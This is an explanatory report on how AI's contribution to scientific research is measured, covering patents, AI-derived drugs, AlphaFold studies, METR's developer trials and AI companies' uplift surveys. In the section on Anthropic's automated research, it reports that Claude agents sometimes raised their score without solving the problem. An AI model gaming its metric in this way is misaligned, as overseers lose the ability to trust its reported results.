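Patent counts also depend on where and why companies file. Inventors in China published over 43,000 generative AI patent families in 2024 and 2025, about three-quarters of the world total, according to WIPO (2026). IFI CLAIMS reports that the number of AI patents granted in the United States has fallen by about 7 percent since 2023, but this does not imply that AI now contributes less to American research.

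Patent citations could measure AI's contribution more closely. Patents cite earlier patents and scientific papers, so one could count the patents that cite an AI tool, or a paper that used one, and compare them with other patents on similar inventions. But these citations are meant to help establish whether an invention is new, so an inventor needn't cite an AI system used as laboratory equipment, just as they needn't cite a microscope.

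There is little evidence from patent citations on whether AI tools lead to practical inventions, but research on AlphaFold addresses the same question. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found 15 to 40 percent more basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold, relative to proteins with one, but no sign so far of more early-stage drug development. Counting only patents would have missed the increase in basic research, and counting only papers would have overstated practical progress.

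### AI-derived drugs in trials

In drug development, unlike in most areas, clinical trials directly test the value of AI's output. Phase I trials mainly test a drug's safety and how the body handles it, Phase II trials test whether it works in patients, and Phase III trials repeat that test on a larger scale.

The best-known figures come from a 2024 analysis by the Boston Consulting Group. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 24 AI-discovered molecules had completed Phase I trials by the end of 2023, and 21 of them had succeeded. That is 88 percent, compared with 40 to 65 percent for the industry historically. In Phase II, about 40 percent succeeded, which is no better than usual.

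*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Success in Phase I depends mostly on the molecule, and AI seems good at designing molecules that behave well in the body. But success in Phase II depends on whether the drug acts on the right target for the disease.

An improvement in Phase I alone would still be valuable. If 52 percent of candidates pass Phase I and 40 percent of those pass Phase II, 21 percent pass both. If the Phase I pass rate rose to 88 percent, 35 percent would pass both, so a company would have two-thirds more successful candidates for the same number of attempts.

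It is not clear that AI caused the improvement. With only 24 molecules, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 97 percent, and the lower end is barely above the historical range. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites critics who note that most AI programmes pursue well-understood biology, where safety problems are already less likely. According to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, some companies call a drug "AI-discovered" if AI helped to find the initial compound, while others do so only if AI drove the whole process. The paper also notes that many of the results come from the companies' own announcements.

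More recently, the health data company IQVIA (2026) compared AI-enabled programmes at emerging drug companies with other programmes at companies of the same type and size. This removes differences between large and small companies, but not differences in the diseases they choose. The AI-enabled programmes had a 75 percent success rate in Phase I over the latest three years, and IQVIA describes the benefit as "tantalizing".

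Phase III results will be more informative, but they are not yet available. Rentosertib, a treatment for a lung disease, was discovered and designed with AI and did well in a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* reports that Insilico, the drug's developer, registered a Phase III trial with 320 patients in July 2026. An AI-engineered antibody from Generate:Biomedicines started Phase III in December 2025. Even good results would be evidence about the AI used to design these drugs several years ago.

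### If nobody disclosed AI's part

Suppose AI did most of the world's research and nobody mentioned it. The measures would show the following:

| Measure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Papers that use AI as a method | Few AI papers, because titles and abstracts wouldn't mention AI |
| Citation gap between AI and other papers | A smaller gap, because the "other" papers would include AI's work |
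| Novelty and disruption scores | Perhaps a change across all papers, with no indication of its cause |
| Inventors on patents | Only people, as now |
| Patents that describe AI | Inventions about AI, whoever made them |
| Patents that cite AI tools | Few links, because nobody would cite the tools they used |
| AI-derived drugs in trials | Few AI-derived drugs, and perhaps better results for the rest |

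Undisclosed AI use would make the citation gap between AI and non-AI papers misleading, because AI would seem to matter less as more scientists relied on it without saying so. Suppose papers made without AI average 10 citations and papers made with AI average 20. If every author discloses AI use, AI papers have a 100 percent advantage. If 60 percent of the papers in the "non-AI" group actually used AI, that group averages 16 citations (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20), and the advantage falls to 25 percent.

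Figures for a whole industry reflect AI's work whether or not anyone reports it. If AI had greatly sped up drug development, the average time from start to finish should have fallen. IQVIA found that it had risen to match the longest of the past decade. This is evidence against a large effect so far, but it is a weak test of today's AI, because most drugs now finishing development were started years before that AI existed.

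## Comparisons before and after a tool appears

An industry's average can change for many reasons, so estimating what an AI tool did requires some idea of what would have happened without it. One way to get this is to compare people or fields that gained a tool with similar ones that didn't. Suppose that an AI tool appears in one research field but not in another, and that the two fields produce these numbers of results a year:

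| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field with the tool | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| Field without the tool | 200 | 240 | 40 |

The second field grew too, so something other than the tool, such as more funding, was probably raising output in both. Crediting the tool with all 50 of the first field's additional results would therefore probably overstate its effect. Difference-in-differences removes the shared growth. If we subtract the second field's 40 additional results from the first field's 50, we credit the tool with 10. We can also compare percentages. The second field grew by 20 percent, and at that rate the first would have reached 120 results without the tool. We then credit the tool with 30 results, a gain of 25 percent.

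Both calculations assume that, without the tool, the two fields would have followed the same trend. They give different answers because "the same trend" means the same number of additional results in one and the same percentage growth in the other. Nobody can observe how the first field would have developed without the tool, so researchers check whether the two fields followed the same trend before it appeared. Even if they did, something else may have changed in one field just as the tool appeared.

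### The release of AlphaFold

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-studied case. Determining one shape, or structure, by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. According to Hill and Stein, researchers had done this for about 130,000 different proteins since the 1970s, less than 0.1 percent of those with known sequences.

DeepMind entered the second version, AlphaFold2, in a prediction contest in 2020. It scored an average of nearly 90 on a scale where the judges treated 90 as equal to experimental accuracy. Winning scores had rarely passed 40 up to 2016, and the first AlphaFold had scored nearly 60 in 2018. In July 2021 DeepMind released the code and 365,000 predicted structures for free. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins.

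AlphaFold's release suits difference-in-differences. The release has a clear date, and AlphaFold's quality surprised most specialists, so few could have planned their research around it. AlphaFold also does one well-defined task, and it came out 16 months before ChatGPT, so language models can't explain the earliest changes. But everyone got access at once, so there is no group of scientists without AlphaFold to use as a comparison. Researchers have to compare people or proteins for which it mattered more with those for which it mattered less.

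### Scientists who build on AlphaFold

The Innovation Growth Lab's evaluation, *Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), counts researchers as exposed to AlphaFold if their work cites one of three core AlphaFold papers, directly or through a chain of other papers. It compares them with the rest of structural biology, the field that studies protein shapes.

| Outcome | Difference for those building on AlphaFold |
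|---|---|
| Experimental structures submitted | 45 to 49% more |
| Publications per researcher | 2.5% more |
| Publications per laboratory | 5.1% more (borderline significance) |
| Papers' chance of a citation in a clinical article | about double |
| Researchers' and laboratories' clinical citations | no significant difference |
| Chance of a citation in a patent | 23 to 34% higher |

Scientists choose whether to cite AlphaFold, and those who are about to determine many structures have more reason to cite it. Matching researchers on their earlier careers can't fully remove this selection effect. The evaluation also found similar gains in publications and patent citations among researchers who built on other leading developments in structural biology. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the kind of scientist who takes up new methods early. The gain in experimental structures is more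 impressive, because it was larger for AlphaFold than for the other developments. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they cannot establish strict causality. Google DeepMind supported the evaluation, though the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the methods and the report.

*The Impacts of AI at Scale* (Yu, 2026) avoids this kind of selection by comparing all structural biologists, whether or not they used AlphaFold, with life scientists in other fields. Structural biologists published no more papers than before. Citations to their new projects rose by 10 percent, their publications in high-impact journals rose by 4 percent, and they moved away from their earlier research paths. The other life scientists could also use AlphaFold, so if it helped them, these figures understate its effect.

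### Proteins with and without a known structure

Hill and Stein compared proteins, rather than people, according to whether experimenters had already determined their structures by July 2021. AlphaFold's predictions added little for proteins with known structures. For the others, which made up 92 percent of a database of about 570,000 important proteins, the predictions often gave researchers their first good model of the structure.

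Before AlphaFold's release, papers about proteins with and without a known structure had grown at similar rates. Afterwards, basic research on the proteins without a known structure rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the others, and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024. Papers on these proteins were also about 50 percent more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it less likely that an unrelated event caused the shift.

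One group of proteins can gain papers relative to another even if the total number of papers stays the same. Suppose scientists publish 100 papers a year on each group, and AlphaFold leads them to switch 10 papers from the first group to the second. The second group now has 110 papers and the first has 90, a relative gain of 22 percent, but the total is still 200. Hill and Stein can't distinguish this from an increase in total research with their main estimate, and they describe their result as a shift in the direction of research.

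The null result for early drug research is imprecise. It is based on the number of tests, for each protein, of how strongly potential drugs bind to it. A protein's structure may not be enough to start a drug project if nobody knows what the protein does or whether it matters in a disease. The new basic research may supply that knowledge, in which case drug research would follow later.

The number of new experimental structures also did not visibly depart from its earlier trend after 2021, even though experimenters were using AlphaFold heavily. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, experimenters often need a similar structure as a starting point for interpreting their data. By early 2024, among projects that had no similar experimental structure to use and reported a starting point, more than half had used an AlphaFold prediction. The comparison of output before and after 2021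 has no control group, so output might have fallen without AlphaFold.

### More output or different problems

*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) did find an increase in experimental work. It measured exposure by the share of each protein that AlphaFold predicts with confidence. After the release, a fully covered protein received 41 percent more new experimental structures than one with no coverage. Among proteins that already had a structure before 2017, the difference was 64 percent. But average coverage is 87 percent, and few proteins have close to none. A more realistic comparison is between proteins in the top and bottom quarters of coverage, where the difference was 14 percent overall and 21 percent for proteins that already had a structure.

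Even these figures depend on adjustments. In the raw data, experimental structures increased most for the proteins that AlphaFold covers least. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to better electron microscopy, which made large proteins and those in cell membranes easier to study. They adjust for the change in microscopy. If their adjustments are right, experimenters did more work where AlphaFold was most useful. They may still have done less elsewhere, so the 41 percent isn't an estimate of how much the field's total output grew.

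Mohnen and Gans also conclude that AlphaFold led experimenters to study more familiar proteins. First structures of previously unsolved proteins didn't increase, and the newly solved proteins tended to be close relatives of proteins with known structures. When they repeated the analysis with a false release date of 2016, they again found a decline in first structures, so part of this pattern predates AlphaFold.

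Sun, Choi and Yin reach the opposite conclusion in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (2026). The share of experimental work devoted to novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated among proteins that AlphaFold predicts with confidence, which is where Mohnen and Gans found fewer first structures. Sun and colleagues assume that the earlier decline would have continued without AlphaFold, but it might have levelled off anyway. They also define novelty differently, counting a protein as novel if nobody had studied a close relative more than a year earlier.

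Sun and colleagues compared papers that use protein structures, rather than determine them, with papers that mention genes but don't use protein structures. Relative to the second group, the share of structure-using papers that studied genes with no experimental structure rose by 5.2 percentage points by 2025. This agrees with Hill and Stein.

| Study | Output | Choice of problems |
|---|---|---|
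| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | More experimental structures, slightly more papers | Experiments on more unusual proteins |
| Yu | No change in number of papers | Away from earlier research paths |
| Hill and Stein | No visible change in experimental structures | Basic research on proteins without a known structure |
| Mohnen and Gans | More structures for well-predicted proteins | Experiments on familiar proteins |
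| Sun and colleagues | Not the main question | Experiments and other research on less familiar proteins |

All five studies found that AlphaFold changed which problems scientists work on, but their results differ on whether it drew experimenters towards familiar proteins or away from them. The evidence that it raised total output is much weaker. AlphaFold may still have contributed substantially, because a scientist who publishes the same number of papers on more valuable questions makes more progress.

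### Losing access to ChatGPT

Economists studying language models have no comparison group like the proteins whose structures were already known, so they have looked for places where people couldn't use the models. On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns, while developers in neighbouring countries kept their access. Unlike the decision to adopt a tool, the ban didn't depend on how skilled or busy a developer was.

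Two studies of this ban used activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and reached conflicting results. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain in the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Experienced developers' overall output didn't change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as debugging. Less experienced developers produced more without ChatGPT. In the first two working days, they were about 10 percent more likely to record any output on a given day. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices had been losing time because they were slow to notice and correct ChatGPT's mistakes.

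In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over four months that included the ban. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced coding output by 6.4 percent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6 percent. Novices had the largest gains in coding output from ChatGPT, whereas in the other study they did better without it.

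Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to capture a cycle of designing, writing and testing code. But a longer period leaves more time for other events to affect Italy and its neighbours differently. Having data on tens of thousands of users doesn't solve this problem, because there was only one ban in one country. Both studies concern the ChatGPT of early 2023, which was far less capable than today's agents.

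During the ban, Italian developers could still use GitHub's coding assistant Copilot and the chatbots Claude and Bard, and they could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues tested for such workarounds and think they made little difference. But if only a quarter of the Italian developers had actually lost ChatGPT, an average fall of 6.4 percent would mean that those developers lost about 26 percent of their output, which is surprisingly large given that other AI tools were still available.

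Longer blocks would give research more time to respond, but people get around them even more often. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, for example. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) looked for ChatGPT's typical vocabulary in preprints and estimated that, by August 2023, researchers had used ChatGPT for about 22 percent of preprints from China and 11 percent of preprints from countries with legal access. Greater demand for help with English doesn't seem to explain the gap, since among Asian countries where English isn't an official language, use was also higher in those without legal access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a shadow market of resellers that sell access to leading models without regional restrictions.

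If we treated China as the group without ChatGPT, we could get even the sign of the effect wrong. Suppose ChatGPT makes researchers who use it 20 percent more productive. Output would rise by about 2.2 percent in the countries with access and by 4.5 percent in China, so ChatGPT would appear to reduce output by about 2 percent.

### Tools that everyone uses

General-purpose models make it hard to find a comparison group that AI has not affected, and the more AI speeds up the comparison group, the more of its effect difference-in-differences misses. Suppose a new language model raises output by 30 percent in one field and by 20 percent in another. Using the second field as the comparison group, the estimated effect on the first would be only about 8 percent (1.3 / 1.2), because the method assumes that both fields would have grown at the same rate without the model. If the model raised output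 by 30 percent in both fields, the estimate would be zero.

Fields that have hardly adopted AI probably differ from the rest in other ways. They may depend on slow experiments or have little digital data, so their past growth is a poor guide to how mathematics or computer science would have developed without AI.

The other requirement, a clear starting date, is also hard to meet. Companies release new models so often that the baseline for each one is the previous model rather than no AI. In AI research, the release date can also be too late a starting point, because companies use their models before the public can. Where every group is already affected by AI, researchers can still create a comparison group by running a controlled experiment that randomly assigns who may use AI on which task.

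## Controlled experiments with and without AI

Every research task has two possible completion times, one with AI and one without, but we only see one of them. If people choose when to use AI, comparing the times of tasks done with and without it can be misleading. Suppose a programmer has two easy tasks that take one hour each and two hard ones that take five hours each, and AI doesn't change how long any of them takes. If the programmer uses AI only on the easy tasks, the tasks done with AI average one hour and the others average five, so AI seems to save 80 percent of the time.

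Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the programmer may use AI on each task. Hard tasks are then equally likely to fall into either group, so over many tasks the two groups will be about equally hard. The average time in the group without AI is therefore a good estimate of the counterfactual, which is how long the AI tasks would have taken without it. When there are few tasks, most of the hard ones may still land in one group by chance, so researchers report a confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data.

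The result of a controlled experiment applies to the people and tasks studied. It doesn't show what science would be like without AI, since the participants still have colleagues who use it.

### METR's trial in early 2025

Early experiments on programmers mostly used set exercises. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) had 96 Google engineers do the same complex task in the summer of 2024 and estimated that AI reduced the time by about 21 percent, with a wide confidence interval. Another experiment found a 56 percent speed-up, but its task was to write a very basic web server, and AI models had probably seen many examples of such code. Experiments on real work instead used measures such as lines of code, which AI can increase by writing longer code that does the same job.

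METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to avoid both problems in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task, so AI couldn't affect what counted as a task.

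On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and two Claude models from Anthropic that are now out of date. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported their own working times. Most also recorded their screens, so METR could check whether they had followed the rules.

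Developers took 19 percent longer to complete the tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced it by 20 percent. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39 percent reduction, and those in machine learning had predicted 38 percent.

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, these averages imply about 119 minutes with AI, while the developers' estimate implies 80. The developers overestimated their speed with AI by about half (119 / 80). A staff survey that asks people how much faster AI makes them could be this far off, or even wrong about the direction of the effect.

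Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five of them contributed. The setting was difficult for AI because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew them well. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The trial provides good evidence about experienced developers using the tools of early 2025, but little evidence about how fast people work with today's agents.

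### The follow-up trial

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on over 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
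| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, the returning developers went from working more slowly with AI than without it to working about 1.2 times as fast (1 / 0.82). But both of the later intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect in either group. The ten who came back may also have differed from the six who didn't.

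METR (2026) considers these results an unreliable signal, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 percent said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the rules.

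Withheld tasks bias the estimate downwards. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, six would take 9 hours each and the other four would take 2 hours each.

| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100 | 62 | 38% |
| Only the six where AI helps little | 60 | 54 | 10% |

If the developer withholds from the trial the four tasks on which AI would help most, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of about 10 percent, although the saving on all the developer's work is 38 percent. Adding more developers who behave the same way only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Losing the developers who are most enthusiastic about AI lowers the estimate in the same way.

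The comparison becomes unfair if developers abandon tasks after those tasks are randomly assigned, whereas withholding tasks beforehand leaves it fair for the remaining ones. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the longest tasks in the no-AI group, that group's average time falls and AI looks less useful than it is.

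Task times were also hard to measure. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and the agent runs for 50 minutes in between. If the task takes an hour without AI, then AI saves no elapsed time but cuts the developer's working time from 60 minutes to 10. Which measure is right depends on what the developer did during those 50 minutes. Some developers worked on something unrelated, which made their time hard to report, and those who ran several agents at once had to divide each hour among several tasks.

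METR published the data, so others could check how much the missing tasks might matter. A blogger who writes as TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 6 percent speed-up across the whole sample. The speed-up was 12 percent for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5 percent for the rest. The developer who gained most was about 25 percent faster. TFD also estimated that the overall speed-up would be about 20 percent if half of the tasks and developers were missing and the missing ones resembled the most favourable ones in the sample.

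TFD presents this as a rough exercise, deliberately biased towards large speed-ups. It still doesn't give an upper limit, because the missing tasks may be unlike any that developers submitted. One developer's example, a drop from 20 hours to 2, is a 90 percent saving. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

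### Comparing one model with another

METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time, which excludes time spent waiting for an agent.

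People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast (8 / 4.4).

Because METR chose the task, nobody could withhold tasks that were best suited to AI, but the result depends heavily on which task METR chose. A script's running time is easy to measure, so an agent can try many changes and keep those that work, which isn't possible in much research.

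The baseline is also an older model rather than no AI. If a person working alone needed 12 hours to reach the same performance, Opus 4.6 would have made people 1.5 times as fast (12 / 8) and Fable 5 about 2.7 times as fast (12 / 4.4). If a person needed 80 hours, the factors would be 10 and about 18. The ratio between the two models is 1.8 in both cases, so we can't use it to work out how much AI has contributed in total.

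### AI feedback on 31,000 preprints

Programming is only one part of research, and most scientists do little of it. The largest randomized experiment on scientists in general, reported in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI feedback on a paper leads its authors to revise it. The team took preprints posted on arXiv between January and June 2024 and randomly chose about half of the papers within each of 150 fields. They emailed the authors a link to AI-generated feedback, which included a review, title suggestions and a grammar check. The other authors received nothing.

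The analysis excluded papers that their authors had updated before the emails went out. The 45,466 authors contacted about the remaining 31,020 papers came from 133 countries and regions.

Within a month, authors in the feedback group had posted 0.044 revisions per paper, compared with 0.039 in the control group. This is a relative increase of 12.55 percent, but only about one extra revision for every 200 papers, or fewer than 80 across the 15,542 papers in the feedback group.

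The average includes authors who never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the feedback was probably larger. If a quarter of the authors read it and the email had no effect on the rest, the increase among readers would be about 50 percent, which is still only one extra revision for every 50 papers.

The feedback also seems to have made authors slightly more likely to use AI later. Among authors whose earlier writing showed little sign of AI, a detector attributed 15.0 percent of the text in later abstracts to AI for those who had received feedback, and 14.2 percent for those who hadn't. Detectors make mistakes, but random assignment should make them about equally common in both groups. The disputed study of preprint authors by Kusumegi and colleagues lacked this protection because it used a detector to sort authors into AI users and non-users.

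It is less clear why the emails had an effect. Any email about a paper might prompt its authors to revise it, and Wang and colleagues sent no dummy email to test for this. They argue that the content mattered, since authors later used AI more and made somewhat more substantive changes. But the emails also advertised what AI could do, which might explain the later use even if the comments were useless.

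The effect on revisions was statistically significant for papers without an author in an English-speaking country (up 19.9 percent) and for papers with few references (up 26.4 percent). It was also significant for authors early in their careers and for those with fewer highly cited papers. For the opposite groups, the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that AI feedback helps most where good human criticism is hard to get. This is plausible, but finding a significant effect in one group and an insignificant one in another doesn't show that the two effects differ.

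The experiment did not measure whether the revised papers were better or whether their authors did more research. It would also be hard to repeat today, because many authors in a control group would already have asked an AI model to review their draft.

### The materials paper that MIT disowned

For about six months, the evidence that AI speeds up science seemed much stronger. In November 2024, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that had given 1,018 scientists, in random order, an AI tool for discovering materials. With the tool, scientists supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents, and product innovation rose by 17 percent. The best scientists reportedly nearly doubled their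 output, while the bottom third gained little.

People were most interested in these results because the paper claimed to follow AI's effect from the laboratory to new products. Journalists and economists cited it as evidence that AI was already accelerating discovery. They also used it to argue that AI makes expert judgement more valuable, since the best scientists were supposedly better at picking out the tool's good suggestions. The prominent MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor had praised it.

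In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked arXiv to withdraw it. Acemoglu and Autor disowned it too. MIT cited student privacy and didn't say publicly what the review had found.

The paper has been withdrawn, so its figures shouldn't be used as evidence that AI has a large effect on materials science. The withdrawal isn't evidence that the effect is small, either. Random assignment protects against selection effects only if the experiment was run as described. Outsiders could analyse METR's data, whereas readers of the materials paper had to trust one student's account of an unnamed company.

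### AI and people on the same research task

Researchers can also give AI and people the same problem and compare their scores. This tests whether AI could replace a researcher on that problem rather than how much it would help one.

Anthropic tests each Claude model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

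In less than a year, Claude went from slightly below this human result to far above it. The size of the gap is hard to state because it depends on the measure. Mythos Preview's final speed was 13 times the person's (52 / 4), but if we count doublings of speed, it achieved 5.7 to the person's two, which is less than three times as many. The human figure also doesn't show what a person could achieve in a month.

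Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If someone had already made the code 4 times faster, the same final speeds would count as a 13-fold gain for Mythos Preview and no gain for the person. Experts have usually worked on real training code for a long time, so the company says the figures don't indicate how much faster Claude could make real training.

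Another Anthropic project, closer to open-ended research, studied how well a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score runs from 0 percent, if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, to 100 percent, if it does as well as when it is trained on correct answers. For example, if the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right and the strong model could get 80, a score of 23 percent means the strong model gets 64.6 percent right, and 97 percent means it gets 79.4.

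Anthropic reports that two of its researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising known methods and scored 23 percent. Agents running on Claude then worked for another five days and scored 97 percent. The Decoder reports that there were nine agents and that each started with a deliberately vague direction. They designed their own experiments and shared their findings on a forum. In total they worked for 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

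The agents scored much higher but worked far more hours. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours and closed about 21 percentage points of the gap per 100 hours. The agents raised the score from 23 to 97 percent in 800 hours, or about 9 points per 100 hours. The last part of a gap is usually the hardest to close, so this difference doesn't show that the people were better researchers. Even so, the agents' main advantages may have been that they were cheap and could work in parallel.

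People also did some of the most important work before the agents started, by choosing the problem and deciding how to score the answers. The agents could see from the score right away whether an idea had worked, but they sometimes found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In a technical report on the project, Anthropic concludes that automated research is already practical when the outcome can be scored, and that the bottleneck is shifting to designing good evaluations.

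The winning method also didn't transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic uses in its products. The agents had developed it on two small models, and it may have relied on quirks of those models. A person could make the same mistake, but agents that try hundreds of ideas against one score are especially likely to find something that works only in that setup.

Anthropic addressed part of this problem in a successor study in August 2026. It had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. The best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. People still chose which failures to work on and how to measure them.

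AI does much worse when success is hard to score automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports a new round of METR's tests, which included tasks that require judgement. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Anthropic's researchers had identified designing evaluations as the new bottleneck, so agents that excel at raising a score may still need people to design the next evaluation.

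Ordinary office work can also be difficult for the best models. Epoch AI gave six of them real tasks from its staff's work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But a model that falls short on its own might still do most of a task and leave an employee to fix the rest. To measure how much time that saves, Epoch would have to randomly assign its employees to do such tasks with and without the model.

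## Surveys and usage logs from AI companies

An AI company could run such an experiment on its own researchers, but it would have to take the best tools away from some of them. Companies instead rely on evidence that is easier to collect. They survey staff about how much AI helps, and they log the code, experiments and agent sessions that staff produce. For a model that hasn't been released, these surveys and logs are nearly the only direct evidence of how much the model speeds up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published detailed figures, but both sell the models they are measuring and decide which figures outsiders see.

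### Anthropic's poll

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they thought Claude made them 50 percent more productive, up from 20 percent a year earlier. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not yet released. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with the model as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway.

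This estimates researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's effective output when computing power is held fixed. Uplift is the closest of the four quantities usually meant in claims about AI's role to counterfactual contribution, but it applies to one person's work rather than to a whole discovery or field.

Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and developers in METR's trial overestimated their speed with AI by about half. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by as much, the true figure would be about 2.7 (4 / 1.5). But they were different people from those in the trial and used much better tools, so their error could easily have been larger or smaller.

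Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks the true figure was much lower, at about 1.55. As Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains, "productivity uplift" could mean the answer to any of these questions:

- How much faster would staff have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, to make up for losing AI?
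- How many times larger would the company have to be to make up for losing AI?
- How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI?
- What fraction of the work does AI do?

Greenblatt's 1.55 is an answer to the first question. Answers to the other questions can be much higher for the same amount of help. For example, a company would rather have staff who work four times as fast than four times as many staff, because a large team can't always divide up a job that one person could do quickly.

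People may also answer for only part of their job. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week on coding and half on meetings, reading and deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding four times as fast and doesn't affect the rest, the same work takes 25 hours (5 + 20), so the researcher is 1.6 times as fast overall. A researcher thinking only of the coding would answer 4.

Greenblatt's figure is a low-confidence guess, so it isn't a measurement either. Greenblatt also has the impression that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. The difference matters a great deal for forecasts. If Greenblatt came to believe in a true fourfold speed-up, the median forecast for AI that automates coding would move from about four years away to about 1.3.

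Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4, but in the system card for Mythos Preview, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic estimated a progress multiplier below 2. The progress multiplier is the factor by which AI speeds up progress as a whole, after accounting for all bottlenecks. Anthropic thought a multiplier of 2 would require an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what its staff reported. Greenblatt thinks an uplift of about 5 would be enough. People who agree on the uplift can therefore still disagree about how close AI research is to doubling its speed.

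### Speed and value

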